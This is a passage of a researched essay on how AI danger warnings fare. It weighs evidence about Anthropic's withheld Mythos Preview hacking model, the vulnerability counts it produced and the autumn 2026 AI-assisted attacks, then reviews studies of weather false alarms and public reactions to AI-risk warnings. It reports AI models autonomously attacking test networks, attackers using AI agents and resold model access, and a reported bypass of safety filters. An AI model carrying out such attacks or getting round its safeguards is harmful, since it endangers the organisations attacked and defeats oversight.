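The simulated network was an easy target. Nobody was defending it, it lacked security tools that real companies often have, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The exercise began with the attacker already inside the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The test supports Anthropic's claim about the model's skill much better than its claim that the consequences could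 be severe, since the organisations that matter most to a country tend to have defenders.

The first results also came from an early version of the model, which caused a lot of confusion. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, so OpenAI seemed to have launched a model as capable as the one Anthropic was withholding. AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. Glasswing's participants had received the stronger version in April, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

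With ten attempts each, the difference between 6 and 3 could easily be luck. The result on the second range is somewhat better evidence, because every other model had failed all ten attempts at it.

AISI also estimates time horizons for hacking tasks, at 80% reliability. In February it had found that these horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above that trend, but it is unclear by how much, because the test was no longer hard enough to measure Mythos Preview, which completed all six of the longest tasks every time.

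### Ahead of the trend in exploits

In June, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined public results from about fifteen tests, most of them about developing exploits, into a single index. Mythos Preview scored about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, which would have reached that score around November 2026. The 90% interval runs from 3 to 13 months, so the model was almost certainly ahead of the trend. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

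The index is less independent of Anthropic than it looks. Much of the jump comes from four sets of tests. AISI built one, but Anthropic built another and supported the development of the other two. Anthropic's support doesn't mean the tests were rigged, and AISI's results also favour Mythos Preview, but a test designed without Anthropic's help would have been more convincing.

Epoch AI was much less sure that the model was better at finding flaws. It found that 21 large technology organisations and projects had recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 level in April and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had just handed out up to $100 million in credits to search for vulnerabilities, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of them. The security company AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.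 But recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, so this doesn't show that a small model would have found the flaws unaided.

While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. The result is impressive, but the comparison has the same weakness, because nobody held the effort constant. Settling the matter would require giving both models the same code and the same budget.

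Epoch AI suspects that the model's practical advantage was that it wasted less of people's time. It produced fewer false reports of flaws and was better at judging which flaws were serious. That could matter a great deal to a team with a thousand reports and two people to read them, because they need to know where to start.

### One flaw in curl

The most awkward result for Anthropic came from curl, a free program for transferring data that has more than twenty billion installations. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes that he signed up for access to the model and waited for weeks but never got it. Eventually someone else ran it on curl's code for him. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg's team reviewed them for some hours and concluded that one was a real vulnerability, of low severity. Three were false positives,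 and the other was a bug with no security impact.

Stenberg had expected a long list of flaws. He concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that it was significantly better at finding flaws than earlier AI tools. He added that this was only one program, and that AI tools in general were far better at this work than the older software they had replaced.

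Curl is also among the most thoroughly checked programs in the world. Other AI tools had already prompted 200 to 300 repairs over the previous eight to ten months, so Epoch AI reads the result as a sign of how good those tools were. That is probably part of the explanation. But Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl another 45 claimed vulnerabilities in November, and the team accepted five, all minor. (Anthropic doesn't seem to say which model the service uses.) By then curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 from all sources. At least a few of them were probably already in the code in May, so Mythos Preview probably missed some.

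### From 37,966 candidates to 629 repairs

Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws its models find in open-source software, along with a disclosure ledger. The count starts with candidates, which *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) defines as every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produces, before anyone has checked it. Outside security firms review some candidates, and then Anthropic or the firms report flaws to each program's maintainers. The May figures below come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

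| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |

The November column includes the work of other Claude models, some newer, so it doesn't show how much Mythos Preview found by itself. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request, and warns that these reports may contain false positives.

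Help Net Security pointed out that as of May, nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed 21,119 of the candidates. Davi Ottenheimer, who writes the security blog flyingpenguin, objected that the figure of 6,202 flaws rated high or critical was the model's estimate of its own findings. Both criticisms are fair, but outside firms confirmed more than 90% of the candidates they reviewed. The rate may be lower among the rest, because Anthropic prioritizes the candidates that look most serious, but the unreviewed ones very likely include thousands of real flaws.

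The severity ratings held up less well. Anthropic's update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), covers 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical and that people had then assessed. About 91% were real, but only 62% deserved the rating. In April, Carlini and colleagues had used a slightly different measure, their reported 89% agreement, to suggest that Anthropic was holding over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more high-severity ones. The May result shows how risky it was to extrapolate from 198 reports.

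By 22 May, maintainers had repaired 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Ottenheimer considered this the most damning number of all. Anthropic gave three reasons for it: the usual 90-day period for repairs had barely started, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many were overwhelmed. A few had asked Anthropic to slow down.

By November the 90 days had run out for everything reported in May, so the first explanation no longer applies to those flaws. Even if all 629 known repairs were of flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of those 1,596 reports would still have no known repair more than five months later. Some of the 967 were presumably mistaken reports or flaws that maintainers chose not to fix, but this is a slow response to what Anthropic had called an urgent problem.

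The slow repairs count more against Anthropic's plan than against its warning. Glasswing depended on quick fixes, but the volunteers who maintain open-source software couldn't keep up with the much faster discovery of flaws. Companies repairing their own code did better. Anthropic's business customers used Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

Outsiders could also use the ledger to find discrepancies in Anthropic's reporting, which they could not do with OpenAI's bullet points in 2019. In June VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, found only 27 repaired flaws on the page, although Anthropic had claimed 88 published advisories when announcing it. The page also left out the one publicly numbered flaw in Anthropic's original research, but the November version includes it.

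### What the sceptics got right

Prominent sceptics included Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who specialises in the safety of software and AI systems, and Gary Marcus, who had also criticised *AI 2027*. Sceptics argued largely that Anthropic had exaggerated to sell its product. A warning that helps sell a product can still be true, so the sales motive matters mainly where readers have to take Anthropic's word, as they did in April for more than 99% of the flaws.

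Another common argument was that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on many tests, and its launch caused no catastrophe. The similar scores came partly from the mix-up over versions and partly from tests that were too easy to show which model was better, because both scored close to the maximum. A few weeks without a catastrophe are also weak evidence of safety, since criminals need time to adopt a new tool.

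The sceptics' claim that GPT-5.5 was equally good was a stronger argument against withholding Mythos Preview than against Anthropic's warning. Anthropic had warned that other developers would soon catch up, so an equally good rival would have confirmed that part of the warning. But withholding the model would protect nobody if attackers could get the same help from OpenAI. The Brown students had made the same objection to OpenAI after copying GPT-2.

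Stenberg's experience suggests another complaint, about who got access. He is the lead developer of a program installed twenty billion times, yet he couldn't use the model himself, while some of the richest companies in the world could. If the aim was to give defenders time, unpaid maintainers of widely used software needed access at least as much as Apple did, and Anthropic's donations and free scans only partly met that need.

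The software developer Simon Willison disagreed with the sceptics in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Epoch AI also concluded that the model's abilities were more than hype, and that if they became widely available, developers would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks. The evidence on exploits supports this, but it doesn't show that withholding the model for two months gave anyone enough time to prepare.

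### Release, shutdown and reversal in June

On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such models. On 9 June it released Claude Mythos 5, and the same month it released another model, Fable 5. Anthropic said Mythos 5 was modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, the model it had withheld. On one test of complete attacks, Mythos 5 succeeded 36.7% of the time, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview. Critics said that releasing Mythos 5 contradicted the warning.

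The release was consistent with Anthropic's earlier statements. In April, Anthropic had said it eventually wanted people to use models of this class at scale, once it had filters to detect and block their most dangerous output. In May, it looked forward to a general release "in the near future". The release also didn't give everyone the full hacking ability. Two days after the release, Epoch AI still discussed wide availability as a possibility. In October, security professionals still had to apply to Anthropic for access with fewer filters.

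So the release broke no promise, but critics could reasonably ask what had changed in 18 days. A company is unlikely to develop and test far stronger safeguards in that time. Anthropic must have been well into developing them in May, when it told readers that they didn't exist. It could have avoided much of the suspicion by saying what the safeguards would have to achieve before a release.

On 12 June, three days after Mythos 5 came out, the US government issued an export-control order. Export controls restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* reported that the order forced Anthropic to disable Fable 5 worldwide. The government reversed the order on 30 June.

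Officials may have acted because they believed the April warning, but that doesn't explain when they imposed the order or when they lifted it. They had heard the warning by the time of the announcement, since Anthropic was already discussing Mythos Preview's abilities with them. For two months, about 50 organisations had been using a model almost as capable as Mythos 5 without any such order. Nor is there any reason to think that the underlying ability had become less dangerous by 30 June. If officials had thought that no safeguards could contain it, they should have kept the order in force.

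Another possible explanation, a reported bypass of the safeguards, fits the dates better. Anthropic's case for a release depended on its filters. A way around them would have made the models more dangerous within days, and a repair could have ended the emergency in under three weeks. But the safeguards of earlier models had given most novices in Zhang and colleagues' biology trial little trouble, and no government shut those models down. A bypass is an emergency only to someone who already thinks the model behind the filters is dangerous, so this explanation also depends on the warning.

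The third possibility is that the order was political. Anthropic had quarrelled with the Pentagon earlier in the year, and an administration that disliked the company might have welcomed a reason to act against it. A sudden order and reversal would fit a dispute that the two sides then settled, but they would fit a technical repair equally well. Even if the administration had a political motive, that wouldn't show that it acted on it. A better test would be whether officials treated another company's model the same way after a similar bypass.

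The most plausible account combines these explanations. The April warning had led officials to see such models as dangerous, the reported bypass gave them a reason to act that week, and bad relations may have made them quicker to issue an order than to ask for a repair. This is a guess based mostly on timing. Whatever the motive, the shutdown shows that a company that publicly calls its own model dangerous gives the government a reason to switch it off, a consequence OpenAI never faced with GPT-2.

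### The attacks of autumn 2026

In early November Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents over the coming months. By then, software companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. But Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts hadn't yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting such flaws.

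Three weeks later, on 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Both statements can be true despite the apparent conflict. The NCSC said none of the weaknesses in the autumn attacks were new. Attackers were using AI agents to more quickly find familiar mistakes that people might once have overlooked for years, such as a forgotten key or an unprotected connection to a company's systems.

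*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers took software that security teams use to test their own defences and ran it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to models. One of these tools was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October. The AI agents worked fast, searched exhaustively and cost little. They were also noisy, so they were easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that later versions might be stealthier. The agency thought ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

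The rise is consistent with part of Anthropic's April warning that AI could make cyberattacks of all kinds more frequent and more destructive. Attacks do seem to have become more frequent, but it is hard to say by how much, because "marked" gives no figure and organisations that have heard a lot about AI attacks may also be readier to recognise and report them.

But the autumn attacks are weak evidence for the warning's more specific claim, that models able to find and exploit unknown flaws would soon spread and could do severe damage. According to the NCSC, the tools gave attackers only capabilities that a typical attacker could already get. The attackers didn't need a model like Mythos Preview, and someone who had never heard of it could have predicted the rise in attacks from the falling price of ordinary AI agents.

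The attacks don't show that withholding Mythos Preview failed, because many attackers used open models that Anthropic didn't control. The illegal resale of access is more troubling for Anthropic's approach, since carefully selecting customers achieves little if others can resell their access. The NCSC's account doesn't identify the resold models.

Glasswing may have prevented worse attacks, because its partners repaired flaws that criminals would otherwise have found. The best available check would be to compare attacks on software the partners had searched and repaired with attacks on similar software they hadn't. If attacks did much less damage to the repaired software, the precaution worked.

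Less than eight months after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, new evidence supported the company's expectation that others would soon have such abilities. On 1 December AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest range, Zero Energy, without human help in every completed run. Zero Energy is much harder than The Last Ones because it has stronger security and AISI had not planted a route for an attacker to find. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.

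The NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) and urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards for the test, so an ordinary customer would not get the same help. The danger from these abilities will depend largely on how well the safeguards hold and how soon an open model can match them.

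## What research on false alarms shows about trust

After each of the four warnings, people saw less harm than the headlines had led them to expect. Four cases are too few to show whether people then stop listening, but weather services have issued thousands of warnings. About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, so if false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings, the effect should be visible in how people respond to tornado warnings.

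### Tornado warnings and casualties

The false alarm ratio for tornado warnings varies across the country. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used this variation to test whether tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 killed or injured more people where the ratio was higher. They used a regression to hold other factors constant. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical gap between an area and the average), expected deaths were 12 to 29% higher and expected injuries 14 to 32% higher. The result held across several ways of drawing the areas and choosing the periods.

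These are large effects on the outcome that matters most. But casualty figures don't show why people died, and areas with many false alarms may differ from others in some way the regression didn't control for.

In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) used a large regional survey to examine whether trust links false alarms to how people respond to warnings. People who thought the warning system made many mistakes trusted the National Weather Service less, and people with less trust were less likely to say they would take shelter after a hypothetical warning. Respondents' impressions of the system's accuracy partly matched the local record of warnings and tornadoes. This fits the explanation that false alarms lead to deaths by eroding trust, although people who already distrust the government may also remember more of its mistakes.

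The survey in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor et al., 2015) found that a county's actual false alarm ratio predicted how people responded to warnings, but did not predict what they thought the ratio was. The ratio may affect people who don't know it because they copy neighbours who have stopped taking shelter.

For *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) ran four surveys with 4,162 residents of the Southeast. They found no correlation between the actual false alarm ratio and residents' estimates of it, and concluded that worries about a complacent public may be exaggerated. Residents of areas with many false alarms still reported taking shelter at some of the highest rates.

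The casualty study is stronger evidence about whether false alarms do harm than the surveys are, because it doesn't rely on people's accounts of their own behavior. The surveys do show that the damage is gradual. Many people who live where most warnings are false still take shelter, so a few false alarms don't destroy a warner's credibility as they do in "The Boy Who Cried Wolf".

### Two hurricanes that missed

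In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical coastal evacuations for two hurricanes, Bertha and Fran, but both came ashore in North Carolina. Less than two weeks after Fran, Dow and Cutter's interviewers questioned 271 residents of two South Carolina resorts at the entrances of large shops. Their paper, *Crying Wolf: Repeat Response to Hurricane Evacuation Warnings* (1998), reports that 42% had left for Bertha and 60% for Fran, and that 76% had made the same choice both times.

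The first false alarm may still have done some harm, despite the increase from 42% to 60%. Fran was the stronger storm, and even more people might have left if Bertha had never threatened them. The reasons people gave are better evidence. Of those interviewed, 21% said they wouldn't leave for the next hurricane, but only a few of them mentioned the earlier false alarms. Most thought their homes were safe enough, and 81% of them had stayed at home for both storms. Dow and Cutter concluded that "crying wolf" played only a minor role.

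The governor may have lost more credibility than the evacuation figures suggest. Only 6 to 8% of residents named his office as their most reliable source, compared with 15 to 18% for the Weather Channel. Almost half of residents said their next decision would depend on circumstances, such as the storm's path and strength, but fewer than 2% of this group mentioned official orders. Dow and Cutter describe a significant loss of credibility for government officials, but they had no interviews from before Bertha, so residents may never have had much trust in official advice. Either way, people could doubt the governor and still leave, because they could follow the storm on television.

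### What people think went wrong

These studies partly disagree because they count different things as false alarms. Trainor and colleagues found that the public defines a false alarm in many ways. If a tornado destroys a barn just outside the warned area, the warning counts as a false alarm in official statistics, but a resident a mile away may remember a narrow escape.

It probably also matters whether people can see why nothing happened. South Carolinians knew that Bertha was a real hurricane that had turned north. People in Carnation, a small town in Washington State, had no such evidence of danger. In July 2020 a siren sounded and a loudspeaker announced that the dam upstream had failed. Residents jammed the roads out of town, but a crew working on the warning system had set it off by accident. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* reports that this was the first of eight false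 alarms in four years. The mayor drives to the evacuation site whenever the siren sounds, and he says that nobody joins him there. One resident who had expected to die in 2020 said she would now wait and find out whether the alarm was real.

A briefing by the UCL Warning Research Centre (2023) advises agencies to be transparent, because this can limit scepticism and strengthen trust. But people in Carnation knew exactly what had gone wrong, and this didn't restore their trust. An explanation seems likely to restore trust only if it shows that the danger was real and the warning reasonable. People can see this if they are told that a storm turned north, but if they are told that a crew set off the siren by accident, they have good reason to doubt the next siren.

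Laboratory results fit this account. In the 1980s the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz told people they were about to receive a painful electric shock, then cancelled it. Each cancellation made the next threat less credible. His participants had little information besides the warning, so their situation was more like Carnation's than South Carolina's.

People can also react to the same false alarm in opposite ways. In January 2018 the state of Hawaii mistakenly sent phones a warning of an incoming ballistic missile and took 38 minutes to correct it. In a later survey, at least one person said he could never trust the state's emergency agency again, while others said they would be better prepared for the next alert. Such reactions could cancel out in an average, which would then show no change.

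Forecasts that miss disasters damage trust too. In an online game by Hembach-Stunden and colleagues, participants saw forecasts for ten seasons and decided how much to spend on protection against extreme weather. They spent less when forecasts often gave false alarms than when forecasts were accurate. Participants whose forecasts often missed disasters spent more than those with accurate forecasts, whether or not there was a warning, because they no longer believed forecasts of safety. People who reassure the public that nothing will happen therefore also risk their credibility.

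### Fewer alarms or better ones

A forecaster who worries about false alarms can warn less often or give a probability with each warning. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, compared the two in an experiment with 388 students and analyzed the results of 354. Each student managed an imaginary road maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000. Under the cost-loss rule, the students should have salted whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%.

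Most students received advice from a computer, which recommended salt once the chance of freezing reached 10, 20, 30 or 40%, depending on the group. Half of these groups also saw the probability. The students rated their trust in the forecasts from 1 (none) to 6 (complete).

| Chance of freezing at which the computer advised salt | False alarm ratio | Freezing nights missed, out of 18 | Trust with advice only | Trust with advice and probability |
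|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 2.42 | 2.83 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 2.69 | 2.77 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 2.57 | 2.94 |

In LeClerc's main comparison, showing students the probability alongside advice based on a 20% threshold lowered the average expected cost of a night's decision from $1,050 to $991, almost halfway to the best possible figure of $920. The students also followed the advice more often. Raising the threshold to 30% instead did not significantly change cost or compliance. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) likewise conclude in the published version, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, that a slightly lower false alarm rate had little effect, while adding a probability improved both decisions and compliance.

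The case for probabilities is weaker if the aim is to protect trust. From the same starting point, adding the probability increased trust by 0.41 points and raising the threshold increased it by 0.27, but neither gain was statistically significant. Across all the groups, students who saw probabilities gave trust ratings 0.25 points higher on average, and those with the 40% threshold gave ratings 0.43 points higher than those with the 10% threshold. Both of these differences were significant.

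But the students at 40% were trusting bad advice. Someone who followed it faithfully would have finished the game with nothing, compared with $15,000 at the 20% threshold, because it missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights. A warner who speaks up less often may earn more trust and still leave people worse protected. (The students did sense that something was wrong, and followed this advice less than the advice at 20 or 30%.)

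Giving a probability avoids that trade-off, and it has also worked for a more dangerous hazard, tornadoes. The standard American tornado warning outlines an area on a map without showing how likely a tornado is there. *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* compares this outline with five formats that include probabilities. In two experiments, people who saw probabilities understood the danger better and trusted the warning more, although colour-coded maps caused several misunderstandings.

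### Warnings that nobody gives

Weather forecasters have to issue warnings as part of their job, but a scientist who suspects an unlikely catastrophe can say nothing. In ten studies with a total of 5,342 participants, Caviola and colleagues examined why people might stay silent.

In the first study, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance that an extremely dangerous virus would emerge within three years. They could recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine, which would be wasted if the virus never appeared. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants who would have to warn under their own names rated their willingness at 4.56 on average, compared with 5.25 for those who could stay anonymous. The named group also worried more about blame, at 4.12 compared with 2.90. Its average willingness was still above the scale's midpoint of 4, so the average participant leaned towards warning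 even in public.

People expect more blame for warning about an unlikely disaster than about a likely one, even when the expected harm is the same. Caviola and colleagues asked 539 Americans to imagine a storm. Some read that it would kill 100 million people but had only a 1% chance of happening, and others that it would kill one million and was 99% likely. Those given the unlikely storm expected more blame (4.39 compared with 3.65) and were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to warn anonymously. Chinese participants were even more willing to pay for anonymity. A group of 498 elected local officials in the United States, who considered a loss of public revenue, showed the same preference for anonymity, but it was small.

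The researchers also asked 500 authors from leading machine learning conferences about warnings of harm from AI. The respondents were more worried about criticism for warning of an unlikely but severe harm than for warning of a likely but moderate one (average ratings of 3.56 and 2.96), although the researchers had described both as equally important to prepare for.

These results all concern the blame that people expect. To study the blame that warners receive, Caviola and colleagues asked other people to judge a warning after the outcome was known. Participants considered the warning less justified if the disaster hadn't happened, a mistake that psychologists call outcome bias and that even judges and lawyers made. In another study, when the disaster hadn't happened, participants trusted the warner more and blamed them less if the warning had stated how unlikely the disaster was.

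So the fear of blame has a basis. But these judgments were about imaginary warners, so they don't show how much blame real ones receive, or whether people fear more blame than they would get. After critics had mocked OpenAI over GPT-2 for months, machine learning researchers still trusted it more than most other companies. That is mildly reassuring for companies, though an individual researcher is less able to absorb a loss of reputation.

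Some people therefore never give a warning because they saw what happened to someone else who gave one early. Nobody can count these missing warnings, but their absence probably also changes which warnings the public hears. If people who see a 5% chance of disaster keep quiet more often than people who are certain of it, the public will hear a disproportionate number of confident warnings, which damage trust more when nothing happens.

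Some reluctance to warn is useful because it discourages careless alarms. Caviola and colleagues found that people hesitate more when the evidence is speculative, which is partly reasonable. People also hesitate more when nobody else has warned, which is a worse reason to stay silent because the first warning may be the most valuable.

### Deadlines for the end of the world

In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made from 1970 onward. By the end of 2020, the deadlines of 48 had passed without the predicted catastrophe. About 43% of the 79 included no mention of uncertainty, and these tended to have more online search results than those that did. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of their forecasts, and other people did so in less than half of theirs. People who include a probability in their warnings may therefore be trusted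 more but reach a smaller audience.

Rode and Fischbeck argue that a string of failed deadlines can undermine trust in climate science as a whole. This is plausible, but *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), Carnegie Mellon University's summary of their work, supports it only with reasoning and reports no measurements of trust before and after a deadline. In the summary, Fischbeck says he might stop taking forecasts seriously himself after watching many fail.

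The record of 48 failures also looks worse than it is. Rode points out that people can observe the outcome of a forecast of the end of the world only if it fails, because nobody would be left to record a success. This applies only to the most extreme predictions, since researchers would survive the collapse of an ecosystem and could write about it. Forecasts from before 2000 put the catastrophe 22 years away on average, and later ones 21 years. This steady distance doesn't prove much either, because the averages combine many different people, and only some of them, such as the then Prince Charles, replaced an expired deadline with a new one.

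Defenders of climate scientists see a much better record. *Climate and nature emergency* maintains that none of the scientists' joint warnings about the climate and nature has been a false alarm. Both sides could be right, because a warning about worsening trends is much less likely to prove false than a predicted date for the apocalypse. Rode advises keeping the physical event separate from its most dramatic possible consequence, so that sound science about rising seas doesn't lose credibility when a predicted flood fails to arrive. The same separation would have helped Amodei, whose claim about what AI models would know has held up better than the expectation of attacks.

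### How people react to warnings about AI

Recent studies have begun to test how people respond to warnings about AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes an experiment in which AI experts each read one randomly chosen text. Three of the texts were warnings: a summary of fears about AI by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older essay by the programmer Bill Joy that focused on other technologies, and a vivid scenario of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was an ordinary news article about AI. The experts' opinions moved only a little, and not clearly enough to show that any warning had persuaded them.

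People new to the subject seem easier to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys taken before and after a talk and debate at Harvard in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. The respondents had chosen to attend and there was no comparison group, so the surveys can't show how the general public would react or how long the change lasted.

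A warning can also make people more suspicious without making them better judges of danger. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) looks at ways of explaining the risks of chatbots to people who ask them health questions. The explanations lowered trust in the chatbots but left people no more confident about when to rely on them. One participant concluded that AI can't be trusted. The study concerned everyday product errors, but a warning about catastrophe could easily have the same effect.

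None of the three studies involves a false alarm. To measure how a false alarm affects trust, researchers could tell half of the participants about an earlier AI warning that didn't come true, such as the one about GPT-2, and then show everyone the same new warning. They could also vary the explanation for why nothing happened, since the weather research suggests that the explanation may matter a great deal.

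### A hazard without a base rate

Someone who has heard twenty tornado warnings has probably lived through about five that were right, and so has learned that tornadoes are real and that forecasters can sometimes predict them. Nobody has had that experience with an AI catastrophe. Without a base rate (how often something normally happens), listeners can't tell whether the people warning them are too nervous or merely early. The tornado studies may therefore understate how quickly repeated warnings of AI catastrophe lose credibility. JungKyu Rhys Lim, a co-author of the four surveys in the Southeast, similarly told Nautilus that how people respond to tornado warnings in a region used to them may be a poor guide to how they would respond to an unprecedented dam failure. The weather results should fit AI-assisted cyberattacks better, because those already happen and agencies have begun to count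 them.

People who stopped believing South Carolina's governor could still look at the storm's track. Outside evaluators such as AISI and METR offer a similar source of information about AI, but they often depend on companies for access to models and data. If the public stops believing the companies, it has less independent information to use instead.

The weather studies are even less informative about warners who create the hazard. Unlike the National Weather Service, Anthropic and OpenAI develop what they warn about and may profit from the attention. Listeners might give extra weight to a company that admits its own product is dangerous, or they might take the admission for advertising, as many sceptics did with Mythos Preview. The critics' motives matter too. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how institutions handle risk, warns that people whose interests are at stake have their own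 reasons to disparage the messenger.

LeClerc's results on probabilities may be hard to reproduce with AI. Over 60 nights, his students could see that when the forecast gave a 30% chance of freezing, it froze roughly 30% of the time. Nobody can check a 5% chance of catastrophe that way. Caviola and colleagues studied a case closer to AI, a single warning about something that then didn't happen, and found that stating the likelihood still helped.

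Of the findings by Caviola and colleagues, those on silence probably apply best to AI, since some of the participants were AI researchers. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, the philosopher Huw Price argues that catastrophic risks from new technology are likely to be rare and hard to study, so anyone who raises them has to speculate. Scientists who do so may face disapproval both as doomsayers and for holding unconventional views. Caviola and colleagues found people most reluctant to speak under nearly the same conditions, and an AI researcher who is the first to suspect an unlikely danger will usually face all of them.

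## How earlier episodes were held against later warnings

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a post on X that accused the company and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the post had 142 million views within about a day and a half. More senior people had given similar warnings for years and no disaster had followed, so critics could cite those earlier warnings against him.

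### What Coxon and Hubinger wrote

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. In his most quoted sentence, he wrote that those building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems act in line with human values, replied within hours that Coxon was right. Hubinger wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low.

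Coxon gave a date but no probability, and Hubinger gave a minimum probability over a longer period. The CBS News headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) kept both "more than" and "could". Maxwell's headline was less careful and gave a flat 10%. Gary Marcus titled his reply *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* (2026), denying a prediction that neither Coxon nor Hubinger had made.

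If Hubinger meant a figure close to 10%, he thinks humanity is about nine times as likely to survive the decade as not. That works out to a risk of roughly 1% a year, so surviving a few years is almost no evidence against his estimate.

### The charge that doom sells

Some critics doubted the warning because of who benefits from it. *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) opens with an alarm over AI from March 2023 that could pass for one from September 2026. In that earlier episode, Elon Musk and others signed an open letter asking for a pause in AI development. Investors have since put hundreds of billions of dollars into the industry, and both Anthropic and OpenAI are considering stock market listings. Serazio, a professor of communication, argues that fear of extinction helps to justify such sums, because an AI that could end civilisation could surely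 also handle work emails.

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a company's boasts about its product and turns them into fears. Vinsel was complaining mostly about outside critics. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026) applies the word to the industry itself, for exaggerated self-criticism that advertises the technology's power. People had already made this complaint about GPT-2, before the current boom. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* quotes the line "The paranoia is the marketing," which was aimed at OpenAI.

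Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. He points out that Dario Amodei was debating the risk from superintelligence in 2013, before either company existed and when Amodei didn't work in technology.

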